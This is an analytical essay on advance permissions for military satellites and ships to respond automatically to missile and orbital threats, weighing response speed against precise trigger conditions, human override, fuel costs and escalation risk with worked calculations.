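# Pre-authorised rules for autonomous evasive manoeuvres: response speed against precise definition of what is permitted

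## What an advance permission to respond contains

An advance permission is authority that a commander or government grants before an event for a person or machine to respond in certain ways if certain conditions hold. Armed forces rely on such permissions where an attack would be over before anyone could ask for approval. Warships and ground-based air defence units have had automatic modes for this purpose since the 1980s. Military satellites are a newer case, and little about them is public, but the matter has become practical. *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the secretary disclosed in September 2026 that his service had put weapons in orbit, without giving their type. News also came that month of US Space Command's first exercise with real spacecraft manoeuvring through simulated contested conditions, described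 in *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (Tingley, 2026).

On 12 January 2007, China struck one of its own weather satellites in low orbit with a missile launched from the ground. According to *Escalation and Deterrence in Space* (2021), the two-stage missile rose from the Xichang launch site to 850 kilometres. The collision left more than 2,600 pieces of debris large enough to track and roughly doubled the amount of debris in space. The United States, Russia and India have also demonstrated weapons that work by impact. The legal scholar O'Meara writes in *Self-defence in outer space* that no state has yet used an anti-satellite weapon against another state's satellite.

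Under the US standing rules of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with redactions, any commander who controls a US military satellite may take "passive action" to defend it. The rules list manoeuvring the satellite, re-orienting it and turning it off as examples. The text is marked as current in June 2008, so the details of command may well have changed since.

A commander with the authority to order a manoeuvre may still not have time to use it. Somebody has to notice the launch, work out that the missile is heading for this satellite, choose a manoeuvre and send the command through a ground station. All of that has to fit into the time budget, which is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. When it does not fit, the authority is useful only if the commander has exercised it beforehand.

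### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Rules of engagement are already a form of advance permission, written for people. They are orders from a competent authority that state when and how military units may use force without asking again. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army reference, gives them three purposes: to pass guidance on force down from the president and the defence secretary, to control the transition from peace to combat, and to help planners. They matter particularly when a commander in the field may be unable to reach higher authority.

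Standing rules are always in effect and centre on self-defence. Mission-specific rules apply only while a commander has authority to carry out a particular mission, as Clayton Swope explains in *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space*, a CSIS analysis. In the US system, commanders request and grant mission-specific rules by message, using a catalogue of numbered measures. One sample message, about an imaginary border conflict, orders ships to stay 50 nautical miles off both countries' coasts. The catalogue set aside numbers 600 to 699 for space operations, but in 2005 all of them were blank, "reserved for future use". Chang (2025), in *Playing by the Rules*, still described the Space Force's rules of engagement as formative.

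Under the US standing rules, a unit commander always has the right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, including force that obstructs the unit's mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent attack, which the commander infers from behaviour. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and the commander judges whether an attack is imminent from all the facts known at the time.

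Any use of force must then be necessary and proportionate. Necessity begins with a hostile act or hostile intent and ends when that act or intent ends. Proportionate force can be enough to respond decisively, even if it exceeds what the attacker used, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what the defence requires.

Some of the same words have stricter meanings in international law. According to O'Meara, the UN Charter generally prohibits states from using force against each other, with an exception for self-defence that applies only when an armed attack occurs. The attack must be grave in its scale and effects, which makes jamming a doubtful case. Force is necessary only as a last resort, when the alternatives are unavailable or would fail. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes part of soldiers' and military lawyers'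 confusion about self-defence to imprecise definitions in the 2005 American rules. Those definitions are a greater problem for a programmer who has to turn them into a test, because a soldier can ask someone for guidance.

A missile climbing toward a military satellite is one of the easier cases in law. CSIS considers it certainly an imminent risk, though perhaps not to human life, and thinks a commander could reasonably defend against it under standing rules. The case of an enemy satellite that only supplies pictures for targeting is much less clear. The missile can still be hard to identify, because a rocket carrying a commercial payload can look much the same for part of its flight.

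### Approval, supervision and unsupervised action

A machine can wait for a person to approve each action, act without approval while a person watches and can stop it (an operator-supervised system), or act with nobody watching. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives American examples of the last two. The Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both can return quickly to human control. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of 1979, needed no operator after its crew had laid it and switched it on. Its sonar ignored surface ships, and it released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine.

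A satellite's designer only partly controls whether an operator can supervise it. Supervision requires a working link, and a satellite in low orbit spends much of its time out of sight of any given ground station.

Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues against requiring supervision of every step. His example is a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition picks its own target within seconds, so step-by-step approval would require 40 operators. He argues that a person exercises enough judgement by deciding to start the sequence, and that people remain responsible throughout. Others insist that meaningful control requires the ability to intervene at any step.

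The example suits munitions over a target group that somebody has just selected. It applies less well to a satellite, because the person who signs an advance permission may do so weeks beforehand and never see the event. The signer is still delegating, which means transferring a decision while keeping responsibility for it, but has much less information, and the wording of the permission has to make up for that.

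### Moving and firing

An evasive manoeuvre is a movement meant to avoid being hit, and it applies no force to anyone. An engagement is the use of a weapon, jammer or other force against a threat. Jamming a missile's guidance would therefore be an engagement, even though it is defensive and leaves no debris.

The Charter prohibits force against other states. A satellite that changes its own orbit uses no such force, so its owner does not have to show that an armed attack has occurred, or even that the approaching object is a weapon. If the object turns out to be harmless, the owner has made an unnecessary manoeuvre, whereas firing on it could have been an unlawful use of force.

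The US standing rules make the same distinction, limiting the use of force in space but not passive action. Before using force, a commander must consider how well the sensors can show the condition of satellites and the effects of a weapon on others nearby. Seven constraints then apply as far as practicable, including a preference for localised, reversible and temporary effects, as little debris as possible, and no interference with another nation's ability to detect missile launches.

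The U.S. Space Force's newer doctrine, *Space Warfighting* (2025), has a similar division. Active defence depends on a finding of hostile act or intent, an appropriate authority, and identification of the threat in near real time. Payload's *The Space Force Outlines Its Guide to Space Warfare* and Defense One (2025) both report that manoeuvrability falls under passive defence. By contrast, authority over anti-satellite weapons has historically stayed with the president or the defence secretary, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

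If necessity means last resort, a satellite's ability to dodge a missile also weakens its owner's case for shooting. The owner could answer that dodging one missile does not halt an attack when a second is on the launch pad, but that requires evidence about the second missile that the satellite's sensors cannot provide.

An evasive manoeuvre uses fuel and can interrupt service. Most satellites cannot refuel, so each burn shortens their working life, and returning to the old orbit takes a second burn. The amount of fuel needed depends on the weapon. SPARTA's *Maneuverability*, an entry in a catalogue of protective measures for spacecraft, explains that a satellite can move out of the path of an unguided projectile. Against a guided warhead, which most anti-satellite missiles carry, the manoeuvre is likely to work only if it takes the satellite out of view of the warhead's sensors. During the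 burn, a camera or antenna may also point the wrong way, and users on the ground may lose coverage until the satellite returns to its place.

A sudden burn also raises collision risk because it puts the satellite on a path that nobody else has planned around. Chang notes that avoiding debris and other traffic already burdens operators of large constellations and military satellites.

Other states could also misread an evasive manoeuvre. O'Meara recounts that in July 2020 a Russian satellite released an object into orbit, which the United States called a weapons test and Russia called an inspection. An unannounced burn that happens to bring a military satellite closer to someone else's could start a similar argument while a missile is already in the air.

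### The parts of a permission

A usable permission has seven parts. The table fills them in for the climbing missile, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | What it settles | The climbing missile |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The measurable condition that brings the permission into effect | A rocket's predicted path passes within 20 km of the satellite, and no operator has announced a launch from that site |
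| Required confidence | How sure the sensors must be | An infrared warning satellite and a ground radar both hold the track, with at least 90 per cent probability that the prediction is right |
| Permitted responses | What the machine may do | One burn from a list worked out beforehand; no jamming and no approach to another spacecraft |
| Limits of place, time and magnitude | How far the response may go | This satellite in its assigned orbit; ignition before the rocket's closest approach; a speed change of at most 10 metres per second |
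| Expiry | When the authority ends | Seven days after signature, or after one burn |
| Means of override | How a person stops it | An operator can cancel until ignition; if the link is down, the satellite proceeds |
| Record of the action | What people can check afterwards | Sensor data, version of the rule, time and size of the burn |

Existing rules of engagement help least in defining the trigger. Under the US standing rules, no set of actions defines hostile intent in all cases, the chart of indicators for space is expressly not a "checklist", and rules of engagement "can never substitute" for a commander's sound judgement. This is sensible advice for people, but a machine cannot follow it, so whoever writes the permission has to find a narrower set of situations in which a few measurements can replace that judgement.

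A trigger for evasion is easier to define than one for a response that depends on intent, because it requires only that an object is likely to hit the satellite. A spent rocket stage on the same path as a hostile spacecraft would justify the same burn.

The limit on the size of a manoeuvre determines which threats the satellite can evade under the permission. A velocity change of 10 metres per second shifts the satellite by about 600 metres for each minute after the burn. That may be enough to avoid an unguided object but far too little to leave a guided warhead's field of view. A higher limit covers more weapons, but each mistaken manoeuvre uses more fuel.

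Limits on place and time have a history in weapons. Work describes an American loitering munition, the LOCAAS, that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared that the risk of unintended attacks would grow with the search area and the length of the mission. An advance permission also becomes riskier the longer it stays in force, because the person who signed it had in mind a particular week, with its scheduled launches and level of tension. The US standing rules address the equivalent problem by numbering rule messages in series and requiring staffs to make sure that only the latest is in use. A satellite's software needs to make the same check, and the permission needs an expiry date so that it lapses even if no one remembers to withdraw it.

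The override terms need to specify whether the satellite may still manoeuvre if the link fails. If it has to wait, an attacker can easily block the manoeuvre by jamming the link first. A satellite that is allowed to proceed will act unsupervised while the link is down, and the signer should know that when signing.

### The tradeoff

Deciding in advance saves the time people would spend briefing one another and choosing, but only if sensors can measure every condition in the rule. If one condition is "the launch shows hostile intent", a person has to judge that while the missile climbs, which takes up most of the time saved.

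The effect of adding conditions can be put in numbers. Suppose the rule has n conditions. Condition i takes time tᵢ to check, a real threat satisfies it with probability dᵢ, and a harmless event satisfies it with probability fᵢ. If the machine checks the conditions one after another, and they are statistically independent, then:

- time spent checking = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ
- share of real threats that satisfy the rule = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ
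- share of harmless events that set it off = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Suppose each condition takes 20 seconds to check and lets through 95 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of harmless events. Using three conditions instead of one reduces false responses, in which the satellite moves for a harmless event, from one harmless event in ten to one in a thousand. It also raises the share of real threats that the satellite ignores from one in twenty to about one in seven. A real threat counts as missed if the rule did not cover it or answered it too late. The three checks take a minute in total, so any missile that leaves a time budget of less than a minute is also missed. Running the checks in parallel would cut the delay to that of the slowest one, but the conditions would still exclude the same real threats.

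Multiplying the error rates of two conditions assumes that their errors are independent. Conditions that use the same radar will tend to be wrong together, so the second removes fewer false responses than this calculation predicts and may still take the full time to check.

Without the announced-launch condition in the table, the satellite might burn fuel whenever a commercial rocket climbed past, but the condition also lets an attacker announce a launch and fire under cover of the announcement. Soldiers have had the same difficulty. Gaston (2017), in a study of hostile intent, found that the very narrow view of self-defence typical of most European states can limit soldiers' ability to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. Extra authority in the rules of engagement only partly made up for this, and it was frequently unavailable in Afghanistan. Leaving the conditions vague would not solve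 the problem. Chang argues that unless every level of command shares an understanding of what is allowed, decisions move up to a central authority and responses slow down.

The number of conditions worth setting depends on how much harm a false response would do, which differs greatly between moving and firing. A needless burn wastes fuel and interrupts some service, while a needless shot can start a war. The same missile may therefore justify a loose permission to move and a much stricter one to fire, or no advance permission to fire at all. CSIS proposes a similar gradation among weapons, in which the lowest practical level of command could authorise reversible measures such as jamming, but a higher commander would keep the decision to destroy.

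## Calculations: how long a threat leaves, and when it pays to act

An advance permission is worth having only if asking for approval would take too long, and simple arithmetic can show when it would. Let T be the time from a missile's launch to impact, or from the moment an approaching weapon first comes into view. Then:

- time budget = T − time to detect and track the threat − time to complete the response
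- margin = time budget − time to decide − time to send the command

An advance permission makes a difference only when the time budget is positive but deciding and sending the command would use it up. If the margin is positive, a commander can decide case by case. If the time budget is negative, even an instant decision comes too late.

### A missile against a satellite in low orbit

The defender has 10 to 15 minutes to observe the launch, decide and act, according to Christopher Bogdan, a retired lieutenant general quoted by Fox News. Bogdan was by then an executive at Booz Allen Hamilton and was promoting an AI product that the company offered to the government. Reesman and Wilson (2020), in an introduction to the physics of space combat for policymakers, write that the missile may reach low orbit in less than 10 minutes.

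How long a threat leaves depends mostly on the satellite's height. A missile that rises straight up with just enough speed to reach its target needs about 7.7 minutes to reach 850 kilometres, where China destroyed its weather satellite in 2007. It needs only 3.8 minutes to reach 240 kilometres, where a US Navy cruiser's missile destroyed a failing reconnaissance satellite in 2008, according to the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). A real rocket takes longer because it builds up speed gradually. Alfano's *Anti-Satellite Engagement Vulnerability* compares a powered ascent of 200 seconds with an idealised ballistic path to the same point, which takes 127 seconds.

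Adding those 73 seconds gives roughly 9 minutes for the higher satellite and 5 for the lower one. The same calculation gives about 10 minutes for a satellite at 1,000 kilometres and 15 for one at 2,000, the top of low orbit. Bogdan's range therefore fits only the upper half of low orbit, and satellites in the lower half would have less time. A missile with more speed than it needs to reach the satellite would arrive even sooner, and Alfano notes that an attacker could choose a quick ascent to leave less time for detection.

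Detection takes up some of the available time. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could shoot down North Korean missiles, estimates that sensors detect a large liquid-fuelled missile about 45 seconds after launch and that working out a usable track takes another 20 seconds. The missile can still change course while its engine burns, so a trigger such as "the predicted path passes within 20 km of the satellite" may not be reliable until the engine stops, which happens at 200 seconds in Alfano's example.

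An orbiting weapon can give much more warning, or about the same. Reesman and Wilson calculate that an attacker on the far side of the Earth, in the same 500-kilometre orbit as its target, would need at least four hours to catch up. But a weapon in a crossing orbit can pass near its target repeatedly without alarming anyone. Changing its speed by about 17 metres per second ten minutes beforehand is enough to turn a 10-kilometre miss into a collision.

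### How far a burn moves the satellite

Over a few minutes, a change in velocity of Δv moves a satellite roughly Δv × t from where it would have been. A burn of 1 metre per second moves it about 600 metres in 10 minutes. The curvature of the orbit reduces this only slightly at first, to about 560 metres for a sideways burn and 570 for a forward burn if the satellite is at an altitude of 500 kilometres. Direction matters much more after a full orbit, when the forward burn has put the satellite 17 kilometres behind where it would have been, while the sideways burn has produced no lasting displacement.

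This assumes that the burn is instantaneous. A 100-newton thruster accelerates a two-tonne satellite at 0.05 metres per second squared, so changing its velocity by 10 metres per second takes 200 seconds, during which the satellite moves one kilometre off its path. Many satellites have only electric thrusters, which are efficient but weak. A 0.1-newton thruster would move a one-tonne satellite 18 metres off its path in ten minutes.

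With 65 seconds for tracking and 200 for a one-kilometre dodge, a nine-minute missile flight leaves 275 seconds to spare, and a five-minute flight leaves 35. If the trigger has to wait until the missile's engine stops, the nine-minute flight leaves 140 seconds, and the five-minute flight is too short to complete the dodge.

A kilometre may be plenty against an unguided cloud of pellets. A homing interceptor measures where the satellite has gone and follows it. Suppose the satellite burns at time t₁ before impact and the interceptor starts correcting at time t₂ before impact. It has to cover the same sideways distance in the time it has left, so:

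interceptor's Δv ≈ satellite's Δv × t₁ / t₂

An interceptor that corrects its course as soon as the satellite manoeuvres needs to change its velocity by no more than the satellite did. If the satellite changes its velocity by 10 metres per second five minutes before impact, and the interceptor's sensor finds it only 30 seconds before impact, the interceptor needs a change of 100 metres per second. In *The Physics of Space Security*, Wright, Grego and Gronlund (2005) assume 500 metres per second for homing when they estimate the size of an interceptor built to attack satellites. To exceed that, the satellite in this example would have to change its velocity by more than 50 metres per second.

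Wright and colleagues conclude that manoeuvring will not protect a satellite from a homing interceptor, which can probably manoeuvre more than the satellite can. Reesman and Wilson are more hopeful, because a warhead has limited Δv left to correct its path if the target moves. The disagreement depends largely on t₂. If ground radars keep tracking the satellite and send corrections to the interceptor, t₂ is nearly as long as t₁ and the satellite gains almost nothing by manoeuvring. If the interceptor relies on an old prediction and a narrow sensor, an early burn could put the satellite outside the sensor's view, which is SPARTA's condition for success.

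Carrying more fuel is a poor solution. *Maneuvering in Space*, a chapter of the manual by Wright and colleagues, estimates that carrying enough fuel for a velocity change of 2 kilometres per second with conventional thrusters would double a satellite's mass. Reesman and Wilson estimate that a shoebox-sized satellite can change its velocity by a total of 100 metres per second or less over its lifetime, if it carries any fuel at all.

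### A close approach in geostationary orbit

A missile launched from the ground needs just under five hours to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up. Wright and colleagues calculate that a weapon waiting in low orbit would take about as long with 2.4 kilometres per second of Δv, and an hour and a half with 4 kilometres per second. Even an hour and a half is long enough to contact a senior commander.

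A weapon already in the geostationary belt is harder to plan for. Moving to the far side of the belt takes days even with large burns. Commercial operators usually take up to several weeks to change position because they change speed by only a few metres per second, so an attacker in a hurry would stand out. But nearly all the satellites there share one orbital plane and travel in the same direction, so an attacker can settle 100 kilometres from its target and wait. It could then reach the target in 2.8 hours at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, or in 17 minutes at 100. Wright and colleagues point out that a weapon trailing its target more closely could strike almost at once if its owner can get a command to it.

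The approach may last weeks, but the attack may take only seconds. A rule triggered only by the attack would fire too late, so the trigger has to work during the approach, when the other satellite has only flown nearby.

One measurable candidate is the shortest time in which the other satellite could reach yours. *Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory* (He, Brown and colleagues) calculates this time from each new orbit that a tracking catalogue publishes. The method assumes a fuel supply, searches the possible burns and finds the path that brings the two satellites together soonest. In a test on a cargo craft's approach to the International Space Station in 2009, it identified all the known manoeuvres. That visit was friendly, so a short time shows opportunity but not hostile intent. However, once the other satellite could arrive before you can decide and move, it is dangerous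 to wait for a clear hostile act.

The calculation is only as current as the tracking data. If orbit data were updated every six hours, a weapon closing from 100 kilometres at 10 metres per second could reach its target between two updates.

### A sea-skimming missile

A missile that flies a few metres above the water stays behind the curve of the Earth until late. Radar waves bend slightly downward, which extends the view a little. The usual formula for the distance at which a radar at height h₁ can detect a target at height h₂, both in metres, is:

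distance in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

With the radar at a height of 20 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the missile comes over the radar horizon at just under 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second takes 32 seconds.

A ship at 30 knots travels about 500 metres in 32 seconds, which is not far enough to evade a homing missile, so the useful response is normally to shoot at the missile. If the ship's own missile averages 700 metres per second and has to hit the incoming one at least 3 kilometres away, the ship must fire at least 8 seconds before the faster missile would reach it. If the radar also needs 5 seconds to confirm the track, about 19 of the 32 seconds are left for the decision, and an officer who has to read a display and press a button will use several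 of them.

A captain might want to see whether the first shot missed before firing a second. If judging the result takes 5 seconds, the ship has to fire the first missile about 4 seconds after the attacker appears on radar, which is before the track is confirmed. Against the slower attacker, which differs only in speed, the ship could wait 65 seconds, so a person would have time to approve the first shot and still fire a second.

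A higher radar would also give more warning. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile at about 235 kilometres, which leaves more than four and a half minutes even if the missile flies at 850 metres per second. The extra time would depend on keeping the aircraft in the air and its data link working.

### What thirty seconds cost in missile defence

Few studies quantify that drawback. An American Physical Society study does so for boost-phase interception, hitting a long-range missile while its engines are burning. A computer could work out where to aim about 65 seconds after the launch of a liquid-fuelled missile, or 45 seconds for a solid-fuelled one, whose engines burn out sooner. The study's basic calculations assume that the defence then fires almost automatically, with no time for a decision.

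For interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea, 30 seconds of decision time would cut about 120 kilometres from the radius of the area from which they could reach the liquid-fuelled model of the missile, and about 135 kilometres for the solid-fuelled one. If the solid-fuelled missile were launched from well inland, no usable area would remain.

Each orbiting interceptor is within range of North Korea only briefly, so the defence needs a great many. To counter ten liquid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession, it would need about 4,000 interceptors with automatic firing and 5,500 with 30 seconds to decide. For ten solid-fuelled missiles, the numbers are 16,000 and 36,000. The delay causes a larger proportional increase for solid-fuelled missiles because an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach a liquid-fuelled missile but only 120 to reach a solid-fuelled one, and the area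 it can cover is roughly proportional to the square of the distance it can fly.

The study assumes that each interceptor with its orbiting housing weighs 600 kilograms and costs between $32 million and $54 million per tonne to build and launch. The extra 1,500 interceptors for the liquid-fuelled case would therefore cost about $29 billion to $49 billion, or over $900 million for each second in which somebody could say no. The extra 20,000 for the solid-fuelled case would cost at least $380 billion.

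Thirty seconds may not be enough. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, estimates in his talk *The "Golden Dome"* that a defence would usually need 30 seconds or more just to establish that a rocket is a long-range missile on an attack trajectory. He warns that such a short decision time raises the risk of firing by mistake. Firing sooner also has technical limits. The American Physical Society cites a 2012 National Academies finding that committing an interceptor before the 65- or 45-second mark is counterproductive.

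The table gives all the cases in seconds. The satellite rows assume a one-kilometre dodge, and the ship rows assume a single defensive shot. For boost-phase defence, the first column gives the latest useful moment to hit the missile.

| Case | Time to impact | Detect and track | Complete the response | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile to a satellite at 850 km | 540 | 65 | 200 | 275 |
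| Missile to a satellite at 240 km | 300 | 65 | 200 | 35 |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 92 | 5 | 14 | 73 |
| Sea-skimming missile, 850 m/s | 32 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Liquid-fuelled missile, smaller fleet of orbiting interceptors | 285 | 65 | 220 | 0 |
| Solid-fuelled missile, smaller fleet of orbiting interceptors | 165 | 45 | 120 | 0 |

### Does the speed of light force autonomy?

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a scenario in which an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit has "mere seconds" to evade an attacker and a "massive light-time delay" makes human control impossible. *The End of the Passive Satellite* (White, 2026), a report from an industry conference, uses "speed-of-light delay" to mean the whole lag between an operator seeing a threat and sending a command.

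A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.12 seconds to cover the 35,786 kilometres between the ground and a geostationary satellite directly overhead. Sending sensor data down and a command back up therefore takes about 0.24 seconds. For a satellite 500 kilometres overhead, the one-way delay is under two thousandths of a second. Even against the faster sea-skimming missile, the geostationary round trip would take about 1 per cent of the time available.

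In ten seconds, the two-tonne satellite with a 100-newton thruster moves two and a half metres. If the warning is only a matter of seconds, as in The Space Review's example, even a fully autonomous satellite would be hit, though a jammer or other countermeasure might still work in that time.

The main delays come from sensing, approval and radio contact. A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres is in view of any one ground station for at most about 9 minutes of each 95-minute orbit, while a geostationary satellite is always in view of the same stations. Satellites in low orbit are therefore the hardest to reach, even though the light delay is shortest there. A worldwide network of ground stations or relay satellites can close most of the gaps in contact.

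Jamming is a better argument for autonomy, and The Space Review makes it too. A satellite that has lost its link cannot receive commands at all. Ryan McDevitt, technology chief at a spacecraft engine maker, told the conference that White covered that autonomy matters when a satellite must react faster than "the communication loop to the ground". That is true, but most of the delay in that loop comes from people making decisions and operators waiting for contact.

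The remedy depends on which delay is to blame. Permission given in advance removes the time needed for approval, and the computer that acts on it can be on the ground. In *CAMmary*, a review of methods for avoiding collisions in orbit, Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues (2025) still consider fully ground-based systems the best option for automating that work. The data on approaching objects come from the ground anyway, and computers there are far more powerful. Their judgement concerns debris and traffic that operators usually see coming well in advance. Against a missile, the case for letting the satellite act on its own rests on the chance that it will have no link to the ground in the few minutes when it needs one.

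### When moving is worth the cost

Having the time to respond does not mean that responding is worthwhile. Suppose the operator puts the probability of an attack at p. Moving costs C in fuel and lost service, and losing the satellite costs L. If the attack is real, moving lowers the chance of a hit by Δ. Moving saves p × L × Δ on average, so it pays when:

p > C / (L × Δ)

Suppose C is 20 and L is 1,000, in the same units. If a burn cuts the chance of a hit from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, Δ is 0.8, and the satellite should move once the probability of attack exceeds 0.025. If the interceptor homes well and the burn only cuts the chance from 90 per cent to 80 per cent, Δ is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.2. If Δ is below 0.02, the burn is not worth making even when the attack is certain.

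Civil operators act on far smaller probabilities. According to Pavanello and colleagues, SpaceX moves a satellite when the probability of a collision reaches one in 100,000, and each satellite averages about 12 manoeuvres a year. Assuming each manoeuvre removes nearly all the risk, this threshold is sensible only if the loss from moving is at most a hundred-thousandth of the loss from a collision. With long notice a tiny burn is enough, so the loss from moving is plausibly very small. A military satellite that has to evade a missile within minutes loses much more by moving.

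Refuelling in orbit would lower C. Melbourne (2024) describes satellites that could move "without regret", meaning without fear of losing fuel or mission time. If refuelling cut C from 20 to 2, the threshold in the first example would fall from one in forty to one in 400. Most satellites cannot yet be refuelled. Reesman and Wilson describe a geostationary satellite that reached an orbit tilted 17 degrees too far in 2018 and used about 40 per cent of its lifetime Δv correcting the error. They also note that a defensive manoeuvre often interrupts a satellite's mission for a while, which may be the attacker's only aim.

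For a shot, the cost depends heavily on whether the threat was real. Let C₀ be the cost of acting against something harmless and C₁ the cost of acting against a real attack. The condition becomes:

p × (L × Δ − C₁) > (1 − p) × C₀

When C₀ and C₁ are equal, this is the same as before. If firing on a harmless object costs 500, but firing at a real attacker still costs 20 because the conflict has already begun, the threshold with Δ at 0.8 rises from 2.5 to 39 per cent.

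### Where the probability comes from

The conditions in the trigger must raise p above the threshold. Each condition in the earlier example let through 95 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of harmless events, so meeting one multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.5. If one suspicious launch in a thousand is an attack and the errors are independent, the probability of an attack is about 1 per cent when one condition is met, 8 per cent when two are met and 46 per cent when three are met. Two conditions are therefore enough to justify the effective dodge, while the poor dodge requires three.

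In a crisis, the starting probability might be one in twenty. That already exceeds the one-in-forty threshold, so the effective dodge needs no further condition, and a trigger set for an ordinary week would be too strict.

Exempting announced launches is risky because they can include anti-satellite tests. The Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* records that Russia issued an airspace notice two days before the missile test that destroyed its dead satellite Cosmos 1408 in November 2021. The closed areas matched the usual ones for that type of missile. A rule that exempted every announced launch would have ignored this test, although an analyst who knew the pattern could have read the notice as a warning.

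An attacker can also change the probabilities once it has worked out the rule. He and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender commits to a rule for raising an alert and the attacker then chooses its best reply. The attacker may provoke false alerts early on, or save its fuel for a move that looks harmless until the end. Alerts reduce the chance of a successful attack, but the defender can stay on alert for only a limited time. Their tests on real orbits cover only the calculation of time to reach a target, and the full game is still unsolved. Even so, the game shows a weakness in the simple threshold, which treats p as independent of the attacker's choices. If the rule makes a satellite burn fuel whenever something passes within 20 kilometres, an adversary can empty its tank with repeated flybys that take little effort.

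### Waiting for more evidence

The threshold is the point at which moving becomes better than never moving, but the satellite could also run another check first. The table compares the average gain, in the same units as before, from moving immediately with the gain from checking one more condition and moving only if it holds. An immediate burn has a Δ of 0.8. Because the check takes time, it lowers Δ, slightly in one column and severely in the other.

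| Probability of attack | Move at once | Check first, Δ falls to 0.7 | Check first, Δ falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 4 | 17 | 0.3 |
| 30 per cent | 220 | 192 | 21 |

At a 3 per cent probability of attack, the satellite is past its threshold for acting, but a quick check is still much better than an immediate burn because it avoids most needless burns. This advantage disappears if the check reduces Δ below about 0.23. At 30 per cent, even a quick check is worse than burning immediately, because it dismisses one real attack in twenty and leaves less time to escape the rest.

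The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general method for this kind of problem in the 1940s. His sequential test does not fix the number of observations in advance. After each one, the observer calculates how much likelier the data so far would be under an attack than under a harmless event. If that ratio rises above an upper limit, the observer acts. If it falls below a lower limit, the observer stands down, and between the limits the observer looks again. With α as the accepted rate of false responses and β as the accepted rate of missed threats, the limits are approximately:

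- act when the ratio exceeds (1 − β) / α
- stand down when it falls below β / (1 − α)

With limits of 1 per cent false responses and 5 per cent missed threats, the sequential probability ratio test indicates an attack when the likelihood ratio of attack to no attack reaches 95, and no attack when it falls to 0.05. If a radar updates every 10 seconds and each update multiplies the ratio by 2.5, the test takes five updates, or 50 seconds, to indicate an attack. If the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer updates on average.

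Fifty seconds fits within the time budget for the satellite at 850 kilometres but exceeds the budget for the one at 240. Wald's test also has no deadline, and an ambiguous track can keep it running between the limits until the missile arrives. A permission therefore has to specify what the satellite does if the evidence is still inconclusive at the last useful moment. A late burn achieves less, so it takes a higher probability of attack to justify the fuel at that point, even though the missile is closer.

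### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice. In a 1992 economic analysis, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by whether their content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because a legislator sets the limit before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time somebody applies them, so rules make most sense for situations that come up often.

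A commander who spends five minutes applying a standard such as "respond to demonstrated hostile intent" may lose the satellite, whereas a court can take months to decide whether a driver's speed was excessive. This lack of time favours a precise rule, even though no state has ever attacked another state's satellite with an anti-satellite weapon, and so rare an event would suit a standard if frequency were all that mattered.

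Suppose that writing and testing a detailed rule costs 90 units more than adopting the standard, and that deciding under the standard takes so long that Δ falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The average loss from a real attack is then 700 units higher under the standard, so the rule is worth its extra cost if the chance of ever facing such an attack is above 13 per cent. This leaves out the rule's own mistakes. It could miss an attack that its author never imagined, or respond to a harmless launch that happens to meet every condition. Human crews on warships have made both kinds of error.

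Kaplow also treated the complexity of a law as a separate question from its timing. An elaborate rule sorts cases better than a crude one but costs more to write. It also takes seconds longer to apply if the satellite has to check each condition in turn. This favours a short rule for the climbing missile. The slow approach in geostationary orbit leaves days for people to apply a standard, so a rule is necessary only once the other satellite is close enough to strike before they could finish.

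### The inputs nobody can measure

Engineers can estimate the fuel in C fairly well, and an owner knows what a replacement satellite would cost. The other quantities are much less certain.

With no attacks on record, nobody can calculate p from past frequency. An intelligence officer can estimate it, perhaps well, but estimates of one in a thousand and one in fifty would lead to different rules, and no data could show which was right.

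Public information about Δ is almost as limited. The missiles in the 2007, 2008 and 2021 intercepts all hit dead or failing satellites, none of which manoeuvred to avoid them. These intercepts show that an interceptor can hit a satellite on a predictable path. How much a burn would have helped depends on the interceptor's sensor, its fuel and any corrections from the ground, and an attacker has strong reasons to keep those details secret.

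L depends on what the satellite is doing at the time. For a weather satellite in peacetime, L may be the replacement cost, but losing a missile-warning satellite during a nuclear crisis could do harm that can't be measured in money.

Escalation is the most troublesome input. Suppose a needless burn could set off a conflict that would do a million units of damage. At a chance of one in 100,000, this risk adds 10 to C and raises the threshold for the effective dodge from 2.5 per cent to about 3.8 per cent. At one in 1,000, it adds 1,000, and the satellite should never move. No experiment could tell those two chances apart, since it would have to reproduce the fears of a particular government on a particular day.

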